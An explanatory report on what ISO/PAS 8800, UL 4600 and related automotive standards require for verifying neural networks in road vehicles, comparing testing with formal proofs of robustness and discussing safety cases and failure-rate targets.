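# What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 expect of neural network verification in road vehicles

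## What are these standards, and what does verifying a neural network mean?

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 describe how a manufacturer can argue that a road vehicle is safe when part of its driving depends on machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They build on two older car-industry standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Much of the difficulty is in perception, where a neural network turns camera, radar or lidar data into objects, positions and labels. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers cannot tell from these parameters how the network will respond to an image it has never processed, so they need another way to check it.

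### One stop sign, two kinds of danger

Suppose a car uses a neural network to find stop signs in images from its front camera. At one junction the network misses a sign and the car drives through. A fault may have caused this, such as a flipped bit in the processor's memory or a bug in the image-resizing code that garbled the picture. The network could also have missed the sign while the camera, processor and code all worked as designed. If the morning was foggy and the training data contained few foggy signs, the network's score for the sign could have fallen below the detection threshold. The danger to other road users is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Error-correcting memory can repair the flipped bit, but it doesn't help with fog, where every component would pass its self-test.

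ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it in several parts. The current edition is the second, which includes the vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). The published scope of a draft for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), limits the document to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's "nominal performance". If a network runs exactly as trained but misses a sign in fog, the problem is mostly one of nominal performance.

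ISO 21448 covers the foggy morning case. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the public abstract of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. It may be in the specification, if nobody wrote down that the car must recognise signs in fog, or in the performance, if the requirement exists but the network cannot meet it. Fog is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the shortcoming. The standard applies where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms producing a correct picture of the surroundings, from driver assistance up to full automation. Its scope excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

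ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies, according to the introduction in ISO's free preview. The document does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers decide at the level of the whole vehicle that a missed stop sign is dangerous, then derive the network's safety requirement from that. According to ISO's public abstract, the document concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks.

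ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 can all apply to different problems within the same perception software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE on how an independent assessor could apply ISO/PAS 8800, explains the division using the document's full text. It describes an AI system as a set of AI components, each of which may be a trained model or a piece of pre- or post-processing. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional pre-processing code falls under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. A bug in the image-resizing code therefore falls under ISO 26262, and a shortage of foggy training images falls under ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 21448. The paper's example, a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery, needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS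 8800 because it has no complex sensors, whereas a stop-sign detector needs all three documents.

UL 4600 starts with the complete vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, publishes the standard and began work on it with the safety company Edge Case Research. Its scope assumes that no human supervises the vehicle or is expected to step in (UL, 2023). If the stop-sign car has a driver who remains responsible for braking, parts of UL 4600 may still help its makers, but the standard doesn't cover whether that driver pays enough attention. For a driverless car, it covers the flipped bit and the fog, along with faulty maps, poor maintenance, misleading training data and much else. A developer can count conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 towards meeting UL 4600.

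### Editions and legal standing

All four documents are voluntary, though a regulator, a customer's contract or another standard can make one of them binding. The rules now arriving for automated driving, by contrast, have legal force of their own. *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (China Daily, 2026) reported that China released a mandatory national standard on the safety of these systems in August 2026. A month earlier, I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, held a meeting in Geneva on putting a newly adopted United Nations regulation on such systems into practice.

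Companies can get products certified against ISO/PAS 8800 even though it is voluntary, but a certificate does not by itself mean that anyone has verified a neural network. In May 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys announced the first such product certification, after an evaluation by the testing firm SGS TÜV Saar, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026). The product is a hardware design that protects data on a car's internal Ethernet. AI systems may rely on it, but it is not a perception network.

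PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a form ISO uses when an industry wants guidance sooner than the full process for an International Standard allows. A PAS needs a narrower consensus than a full standard, and after six years at most, ISO must either turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO 21448 began as a 54-page PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which the 181-page full standard replaced in June 2022.

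ISO is now developing ISO/PAS 8800 into a full International Standard. Its catalogue marks the 172-page first edition as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 the responsible committee registered two parts of the new standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to hold the definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to hold general requirements that apply to any AI technology, which later parts are to refine for particular methods such as machine learning. An earlier proposal, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), would have produced another PAS, but ISO dropped it in March. Registration comes before any committee draft, so the December 2024 text is still in use and will probably remain so for some time.

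Work on two companion reports began in June 2026, and they may matter more for verification than the new general requirements. The first, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), is an international project listed under the German standards body's name. The second, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), appears from its title to cover what a developer would want to know when choosing between tests and proofs. A worked example from the British standards body, BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), is already public and applies selected parts of ISO/PAS 8800 to an object-detection function.

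Some of the people writing standards consider the present guidance too general. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state-media report in German, describes a new international standards project under joint Chinese and American leadership. According to the report, existing standards on automotive AI safety offer only principles, without detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, wants the new standard to include numerical targets. Li starts from a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, could have one incident every day and still meet that target, so its strictness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The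 report gives no project number, and it is unclear whether the work belongs to the new ISO 8800 series.

ISO is also revising the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The draft of ISO 26262's Part 8, which covers supporting processes including verification and confidence in software tools, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO began studying a new working draft of ISO 21448 in July.

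UL 4600 changes less often than it used to. UL published the first edition in April 2020, the second on 15 March 2022, and the third, which added self-driving trucks, on 17 March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's online store still lists the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

### The safety case

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both expect the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neither contains a test that a car passes or fails. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) presents the safety case as the feature that distinguishes UL 4600 from a traditional UL standard. ISO/PAS 8800 calls the part that concerns AI an "assurance argument".

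For the stop-sign car, the top-level claim might be that the car stops at stop signs reliably enough on the streets where it operates. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, for instance that the network finds nearly all signs from far enough away to brake, and that a map of known signs makes up for most of the misses. The developer supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as detection rates on labelled images or an audit of the map. A reviewer then looks for weaknesses in the argument. For example, the test images might contain no fog, or road crews might put up temporary signs faster than anybody updates the map.

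Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds in which its designers mean it to operate. A developer can exclude fog from the ODD, but UL 4600 then requires the developer to argue that leaving it out creates no unacceptable risk. The scope text gives a similar example with snow. A car may meet snow that no forecast predicted, so the developer has to show in the safety case that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in that place for the occasional stop in traffic to be an acceptable risk.

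A drawback of requiring an argument rather than a checklist is that two competent developers can produce quite different evidence for the same stop-sign detector, and each can defend its own. UL acknowledges in its summary that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. ISO also chose an argument over a checklist, and explains in the preview's introduction that AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes so quickly, that the committee considered it impossible to give detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough remaining risk.

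### Verification by test and verification by proof

In the standards, verification means checking that something meets its stated requirements, by any suitable method. Validation means checking that a system which meets those requirements is safe in its intended use. Testing counts as verification and makes up most of it. The methods Skoglund and colleagues consider suitable for AI systems include adding noise to the inputs, measuring error rates with a confidence interval, using the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, and having experts design difficult cases. All of these involve running the network on some inputs and drawing conclusions about the rest.

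Computer scientists who work on "neural network verification" usually mean something much narrower. For them, to verify a network is to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including all the inputs that nobody will ever try. The longer name is formal verification. The property they study most is local robustness: starting from one given input, the network's output stays acceptable for all inputs within a stated distance of it. Write *f* for the network, *x*₀ for the given image, ε for the distance and *A* for the set of acceptable outputs. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if

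$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x) \in A.$$

Suppose *x*₀ is a photograph of a stop sign and *A* contains every output that ranks "stop sign" above all other labels. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε set to 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the formula covers every picture made by changing each value by at most 2, a difference that most people would not notice. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 2,147 such pictures. A proof covers all of them, including any that an attacker would look for, while a million tests would cover almost none.

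The guarantee covers every image in its set, but none outside it. It concerns one photograph, so a different sign, or the same sign from ten metres closer, needs its own proof. The guarantee also doesn't cover fog, which changes many pixels by far more than two steps and in a pattern the formula does not describe. Testing the network on a thousand photographs from foggy roads does provide evidence about fog, though this evidence is logically weaker than a proof because the network may still fail on the next photograph.

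The two meanings cause misunderstandings. Skoglund and colleagues write that, for most types of AI system, formal methods cannot determine whether the model fulfils its safety requirements. If the requirement is "find stop signs in fog", they are right, because a proof would need a mathematical definition of the set of all foggy pictures of stop signs, and nobody has one. But the claim is too broad if it covers every requirement an engineer might place on a network, because local robustness can be stated exactly in mathematics. How large a network such proofs can handle is a separate question.

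Both documents appear to accept proof as evidence but to expect testing. UL 4600 is technology-neutral and lets developers combine different kinds of argument, which leaves room for a theorem. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers who want more guidance to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks. But the verification headings in the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 refer to testing the AI component and to virtual versus physical testing, and none mentions proof. Headings are weak evidence of what the text beneath them says, so this reading still needs to be checked against the detailed requirements of both documents, the way developers apply them, and what formal verification can now do for driving networks.

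## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require as verification?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test a neural network both by itself and as part of the system around it. They may add a mathematical proof, but nothing in the public text requires one or allows it to replace the tests.

ISO sells the full document, so this section relies on public previews and secondary accounts. ISO's free preview of the December 2024 edition contains the whole introduction and every clause title, and ISO's draft dated August 2024 has more detailed headings for the annexes. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a British worked example on object detection, is the best public account of the requirements themselves. Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's. The example restates the requirements phase by phase,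 though not all of them, and keeps the word "shall", which marks an obligation in ISO's documents.

### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on a network

After the vehicle-level analysis sets the AI system's safety requirements, engineers follow Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 to refine them into "AI safety requirements" that can be checked on a trained model. According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. The developer must also justify the whole set as a reasonable way to meet the vehicle's needs.

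*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026), gives a worked example. A car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways, and a perception module has to recognise whether the car is on one. The initial requirement is only that the system use diverse sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD. The paper derives nine requirements from this, most of them with numbers. For example, the module must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the GPS position is wrong by up to 5 metres, when the camera image is noisy, or in light to moderate rain or fog. It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

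Proof would suit some of these requirements better than others. A GPS error of up to 5 metres defines an exact set of inputs, so a proof could in principle cover every error in that range for a given recording. Moderate fog has no equally exact definition. The 0.80 threshold rule concerns conventional code, to which engineers can apply long-established formal methods. The 99% figure is a rate across driving conditions, which a proof of local robustness around one input doesn't establish.

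The list doesn't make clear whether its limit of one false classification refers to a single output or a whole episode of consecutive errors. The module must compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road at that rate, it produces 180,000 classifications in ten hours. At 99% accuracy, 1,800 of those would be wrong, which is 1,800 times the limit if each error counts separately. The paper presents its list as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to settle how to count errors before it could write a pass criterion.

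Clause 9 also requires a definition of the input space, which Hawkins divides into a semantic and a syntactic part. The semantic part describes the world in which the car operates, including roads, weather and objects. The syntactic part describes the data that reaches the AI system, such as the size and resolution of images. Safety requirements mostly concern the semantic part, while formal verification works on numbers in the syntactic part. A developer who proves something about pixel values therefore needs separate evidence that those values correspond to the road conditions in the requirement.

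If the AI system fails a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team can restrict the operating conditions, add another type of sensor or build in redundancy. Skoglund and colleagues list all three as ways to make the AI system's task more feasible. A proof could be useful here because it applies to an exactly defined set of inputs.

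Clause 10, which covers the design phase, requires the developer to justify the choice of AI technology, allocate requirements to components, and argue that the design and training measures are effective. The developer must also compare the model's development environment with the one in which it will run. This comparison matters for proofs as well as tests, because engineers often compress a network to fit the car's processor. The compressed network is a different mathematical function, so a proof about the original does not automatically hold for it.

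### Why a wrong output need not be a bug

An error in ordinary software can usually be traced to a line of code that departs from the specification, and a programmer can correct that line. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, there may be no such line. The code can perform every multiplication and addition correctly and still produce a score too low for the pedestrian to be detected.

In the preview's introduction, ISO explains that the causal model in Clause 6 describes the sources of functional insufficiencies, and that the document uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The model's parts, as named in the clause titles, are a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the root causes may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the AI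 model.

The hands-off driving case from Abbaspour and colleagues is an example of such a chain. Something goes wrong in learning, so the module does not properly distinguish motorways from roads that resemble them. This has no effect until the car travels along a motorway-like road close to a real motorway. The module then wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle, even though every program in the chain may have run as intended.

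More fundamentally, these failures are treated as insufficiencies because a defect is a departure from a specification, and perception has no complete specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. A training set is not a substitute for a complete specification, because it covers only the cases in it, while a specification can cover infinitely many. The developer therefore looks for the cause of a failure in the data, the requirements or the design, and may respond by adding images, adding a requirement or limiting where the car operates.

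Hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults remain a matter for ISO 26262, as Hawkins reports.

### The tests that Clause 12 requires

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) quotes ISO/PAS 8800's definition of verification, which requires "objective evidence" but does not specify a method. A valid proof would be very strong objective evidence.

The requirements in Clause 12, on verification and validation, are more specific. As Hawkins restates them, the developer must:

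- provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements, and for confidence that it has no unintended functionality or properties;
- test every AI component that can run by itself, and test the integrated AI system;
- derive the test cases by an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262-6, the software part of that standard;
- give every test case pass/fail criteria, and choose test cases that adequately verify the requirements within the specified input space;
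- integrate the components in planned steps, verify the result, and validate the AI system inside the larger system that uses it.

A developer could use a formal proof as evidence of conformity, since that item doesn't specify a method. But testing is mandatory, even for a team that managed to prove its network met every safety requirement.

ISO 26262-6 offers four methods for deriving test cases: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It includes a requirement that the car shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate the distance with an error of at most 1 metre. Analysis of this requirement leads to tests that measure this error at various distances.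 Boundary values add pedestrians at 49, 50 and 51 metres. Error guessing draws on experience, so an engineer might add people carrying umbrellas or pushing bicycles.

Equivalence classes are harder to transfer to a network. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that should produce similar responses, such as adults in daylight and children at dusk, and tests a few members of each. This is reasonable for ordinary code because inputs in the same class often follow the same path through the program. But nothing guarantees that a network will produce similar outputs for two photographs of adults in daylight, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter its output, so passing one test is weaker evidence about the rest of the class. A proof of local robustness would provide this guarantee for a very small class, the images within a distance ε of the one tested. A developer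 could use such proofs to strengthen the tests that Clause 12 already requires.

Pass/fail criteria raise another difficulty. Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system can meet the 50-metre requirement with certainty, so thorough testing will always find violations. Each violation would be serious under ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki explain that programmers can eliminate every software error on inputs they know about, whereas a trained network normally gets some of its test examples wrong. ISO/PAS 8800 appears to deal with this through rates and thresholds. One clause title includes "metrics, measurements and threshold design", and an annex covers typical performance metrics. A criterion might then allow a few misses across a thousand images.

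The requirement about unintended functionality is the hardest to satisfy by testing alone. A network may pass every pedestrian test because it has learned to recognise pavements, where most pedestrians in the test images stand. Salay and Czarnecki count a test passed for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, and propose that developers analyse why each test passed or failed. Proof is also limited, because it can rule out an unwanted behaviour only after somebody has thought of it and described it mathematically.

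Clause 11 adds separate verification of the datasets.

### From a failed test to the assurance argument

Clause 13 covers safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise its aims as finding errors that could violate the safety requirements, identifying their causes, and supporting measures against them. They recommend mostly established techniques. In fault tree analysis, for instance, an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis traces a component's possible failures forwards to their consequences.

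In the analysis that Skoglund and colleagues describe, the team responds to a failed test by estimating the risk that the failure represents, looking for its root cause, and choosing measures to prevent, detect or control it. These measures may change the requirements, the dataset, the model or the development process, so the team often returns to an earlier phase. A formal verification tool could also supply failures for this analysis. When it fails to prove a property, it sometimes produces a counterexample, an actual input for which the network gives an unacceptable output, and an engineer can analyse that input like any other failed test.

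Clause 8 brings the results together in the assurance argument. The clause titles cover categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. Annex B contains an example structure for supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. The ISO draft's headings for this annex include "assurance claim points", with one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. In safety-case practice, an assurance claim point marks where the developer gives a further argument for trusting that part of the case.

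A developer who relied on a proof would probably need to show that the theorem corresponds to the safety requirement it supports, that the network in the proof is the one in the car, and that the verification tool is correct. Clause 15 covers confidence in software tools, including those that support the AI safety lifecycle, and seems to apply to formal verifiers.

### Where proof might appear

Neither the verification headings nor the other clause and annex titles in the published edition mention proof, and the draft's more detailed headings don't either. The draft's Annex G, on design and development measures, lists several techniques, including robust learning, confidence calibration, saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an image influenced an output) and data augmentation. "Robust learning" could include training methods that make a network easier to verify, but we can't tell from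 the heading alone.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 but not to the second part of that series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), which sets out a methodology for formal methods. The second part appeared 16 months before ISO/PAS 8800, so the committee could have cited it. The omission is only weak evidence of the committee's view, because the introduction presents TR 24029-1 as an example and an overview of robustness assessment can include formal methods. Still, other committees name formal methods when they intend to cover them. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard on testing AI, lists them in its scope with simulation and evaluation.

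Secondary accounts differ on the verification methods. Hawkins applies a tool that produces both test and formal verification evidence, and presents this as a way to satisfy the document. Skoglund and colleagues list no form of proof among the methods. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, report that the document treats robustness as one of several safety-related properties of a model, along with generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They say it recommends measures including redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. Their table dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, two years too early, so the table may be unreliable on details. A summary by the testing-software company Parasoft describes a strategy of large datasets, millions of simulations, failure-rate measurements and robustness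 tests.

Hawkins's example shows that at least one expert close to the standard considers formal evidence acceptable. It does not show that the document recommends such evidence. A few passages could settle this, and the preview gives only their titles:

| Passage | Subject | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5.2 | Categories of evidence | 1 page |
| 12.5.3 | Methods for testing the AI component | 2 pages |
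| Annex C | Gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning | 7 pages |
| Annex F | Software units within neural networks | 3 pages |
| Annex G | Design and development measures | 15 pages |
| Bibliography | Works cited | from page 167 |

ISO labels all eight annexes "informative", meaning they provide explanation and examples but impose no requirements. A mention of formal verification in an annex therefore wouldn't make it compulsory. A mention in 12.5.3 would carry more weight because that passage is in the main text.

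### How ISO 26262 grades proof of ordinary software

Annex C is the most promising of these places because ISO 26262-6, which it adapts, does name formal verification. That standard assigns every safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. Tables grade the methods for each level, with a double plus for "highly recommended", a single plus for "recommended", and a small circle for no recommendation for or against.

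Salay and Czarnecki reproduce the eight methods for verifying a software unit listed in the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011): walk-through, inspection, semi-formal verification, formal verification, control flow analysis, data flow analysis, static code analysis and semantic code analysis. In commonly circulated copies of the table, formal verification has a circle (no recommendation) at levels A and B and a single plus (recommended) at C and D. So even for the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 recommends proof of ordinary code but does not highly recommend it. If ISO/PAS 8800 says little about proof, it follows the earlier standard in not emphasizing it.

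Salay and Czarnecki also measured how many of the standard's methods still work for machine learning. For an integrity level *a*, they computed

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

where the sum runs over the methods *m*. *C(m)* is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 if it does not. *R(m,a)* is the weight of the recommendation, 2 for highly recommended and 1 for recommended. They averaged the score over the four levels. When developers have a specification but cannot interpret the model's inner workings, the score is 0.26 for verification methods and 0.97 for testing methods. With an interpretable model but no specification, the scores are 0.50 and 0.52. A neural network for perception has both problems at once, so its position is worse than either pair suggests.

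Most of the verification methods in ISO 26262 require a person to read and understand the code, which nobody can do with millions of trained parameters. Tests need only inputs and outputs, which helps to explain why a standard adapted from ISO 26262 would depend on them. Formal verification hardly affects the scores because it has no weight at levels A and B and the lowest nonzero weight at C and D.

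In 2018 the two researchers still thought developers could write a partial specification, covering whatever they could state exactly, and then try to prove that the trained model satisfied it. They cited an early solver for checking properties of deep networks as work in this direction. Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, safety specialists at the consultancy Adelard, describe the obstacle in *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance for the University of York. They write that formal methods traditionally assume engineers can determine what a system does from how they design and implement it, and that this assumption does not hold for machine-learning systems as a whole.

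Annex C's treatment of the formal verification entry is not public. The draft headings show that one section adapts ISO 26262-4, on the system level, and another adapts ISO 26262-6. If the second section goes through that standard's tables method by method, it must keep formal verification, change it or mark it as unsuitable. Parasoft reports that ISO/PAS 8800 lets teams depart from traditional methods that do not fit AI, and gives static analysis and code coverage as examples. Annex F could also matter, because ISO 26262-6 applies these methods to software units, and somebody has to decide whether a unit is a whole network, a layer or something smaller. A single layer is much easier to verify than a whole network, but it is hard to state a safety requirement for a layer.

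ISO notes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO 26262 is sufficient by itself for some AI technology. Developers of such a system would work directly from ISO 26262's graded tables, which list formal verification among the recommended methods at the two highest levels. ISO 26262 alone is unlikely to be sufficient for a large perception network.

### Missing targets for the AI component

ISO 26262 can grade methods because engineers have long experience of what works for ordinary code. ISO says it avoids detailed requirements for AI because the uses are varied and the technology changes quickly. That is a fair reason not to prescribe a method, but a less convincing reason not to grade methods, if the body of the text does leave them ungraded. A graded list can include a method without recommending for or against it, and the committee can revise the list.

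Werling and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates or other measurable targets for developers to verify the AI component against. They say the other standards do not provide this breakdown for a car that drives itself while the driver looks away. ISO 21448 suggests one but is vague about how to do it. ISO 26262 expects engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for perception systems. The objection is credible because Werling and colleagues come from BMW and its partners, and developed their own framework to get an actual product approved, a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

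The problem is smaller when a driver supervises the car. The paper considers a lane-keeping system with a mechanism that limits how sharply it can steer. A driver can correct the remaining errors, so one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and the manufacturer can demonstrate that rate with field tests of the complete car. Without a driver, the acceptable rate is far too low to demonstrate with such tests, so the safety argument must depend on evidence about the components.

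A simplified example from the paper shows what a breakdown involves. A car has three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A standard statistical estimate adds 1 to the number of misses and 2 to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

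$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, the manufacturer would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. The calculation needs only a hundredth of that data. An engineer can also start with an acceptable failure rate for the car and calculate how often each sensor, including the neural network behind the camera, may fail.

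The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that thick fog blinds both the camera and the lidar in one out of 1,000 encounters. The car then fails at least once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as the formula predicts. BMW's framework analyzes such dependencies separately. A developer who used the simple formula to set the camera network's target could verify that the network fully meets it, even though the target was far too lenient.

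ISO can reasonably reply that it placed hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope, so the other standards should fill the gap. Hawkins likewise takes the permissible number of missed signs from a vehicle-level analysis, without showing the calculation. The duty to report unmet requirements helps only in part, because it reveals when a network misses its target but not whether the target was right. Abbaspour and colleagues propose estimating the whole system's risk from test results, comparing it with a limit such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the component requirements if the risk is too high. This could work, but it requires a reliable estimate of how often very rare events occur, and component targets were attractive because that is difficult to obtain.

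## What does UL 4600 ask of machine learning?

UL 4600 requires a developer to argue that the machine learning in a driverless vehicle is acceptably safe and to support the argument with evidence, most of which the developer may choose. ISO/PAS 8800 makes testing of the AI component compulsory, whereas UL 4600 consists mainly of criteria for judging a safety case. According to the scope of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), it does not define a process, and any reasonable way of listing hazards can be acceptable. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A few pieces of work are compulsory, such as a hazard log, the developer's record of known dangers.

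The developer even has a say in what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote UL 4600's definition, under which an item is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The "item" is the vehicle plus whatever else its safety depends on, such as maps, remote services and maintenance. The author of the safety case must therefore define safety and then show that the item achieves it. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600.

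### Clauses, prompt elements and grades

Each clause contains a requirement, followed by lists of prompt elements, which are points a developer has to consider in meeting it. Koopman described the lists to Mobility Engineering as "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to spotting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The lists make up much of the standard, which is 291 pages long in its third edition. UL describes them as non-exhaustive, so a developer who has worked through every item may still need to consider points that aren't listed.

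Prompt elements are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. On the usual reading, a developer cannot omit a mandatory element and may omit a required one only if it cannot apply to the vehicle. The developer may also, on this reading, omit a highly recommended element if they record a reason, and may freely omit a recommended one. Borderline cases should be settled by the wording of the standard.

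Koopman and Widen give 6.1.1.3.a as an example of a highly recommended element, which is to add up the risks of the whole item instead of judging each alone. Suppose engineers have listed 200 hazards and expect each to cause one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. Each hazard looks negligible, but together they would cause two serious injuries per million kilometres. A perception team that assessed only its own hazard would miss the problem.

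After considering a prompt element, the developer can often exclude the condition from the ODD and argue for the exclusion, as with snow, rather than make the vehicle cope with it. Another example in the third edition's scope is unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer argues that the map and a virtual boundary will keep the vehicle off all of them. The argument also has to cover paved roads that are open to traffic but unmarked for a few days after repaving, so somebody has to find out about such roadworks quickly.

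### The machine-learning clause

UL (2019) released the December 2019 voting draft free for personal use, and the vast majority of its content is identical to that of the first edition. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the draft cover sensing, perception and machine learning. The machine-learning clause covers architecture and training, data, robustness to variation in the inputs, and changes after deployment. The third edition's published scope indicates what a developer must consider for each of these subjects, but does not list the individual prompt elements or their grades.

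A developer may use any network architecture but has to justify the choice. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the standard explicitly identifies non-determinism as a difficulty with neural networks. Training is one source of non-determinism, because it usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Two training runs on the same data then produce different networks, which fail on different inputs. If the developer tests one and installs the other, the test results don't describe the installed network. The standard also covers defects in engineering tools, and training software is one of these tools.

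UL 4600 covers inaccurate, incomplete or biased data of every kind, including training data, test data and reports from the field. Separating training images from test images is not enough to prevent these flaws. If both come from the same drives, and those drives included no wheelchair users, a high test score is no evidence that the network can detect wheelchair users.

A proof of local robustness would fit most naturally under robustness to input variation. The scope includes misleading sensor data, and Pavlitska and colleagues report that UL 4600 also names adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of networks to fail on inputs that someone has altered to cause a failure. One of their own examples is a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network detect an empty road. UL 4600 leaves the details of information security to other standards, but its scope includes physical attacks and foreseeable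 abuse, so a developer would find it hard to argue that the sticker is out of scope. A proof about small changes to every pixel would not cover the sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

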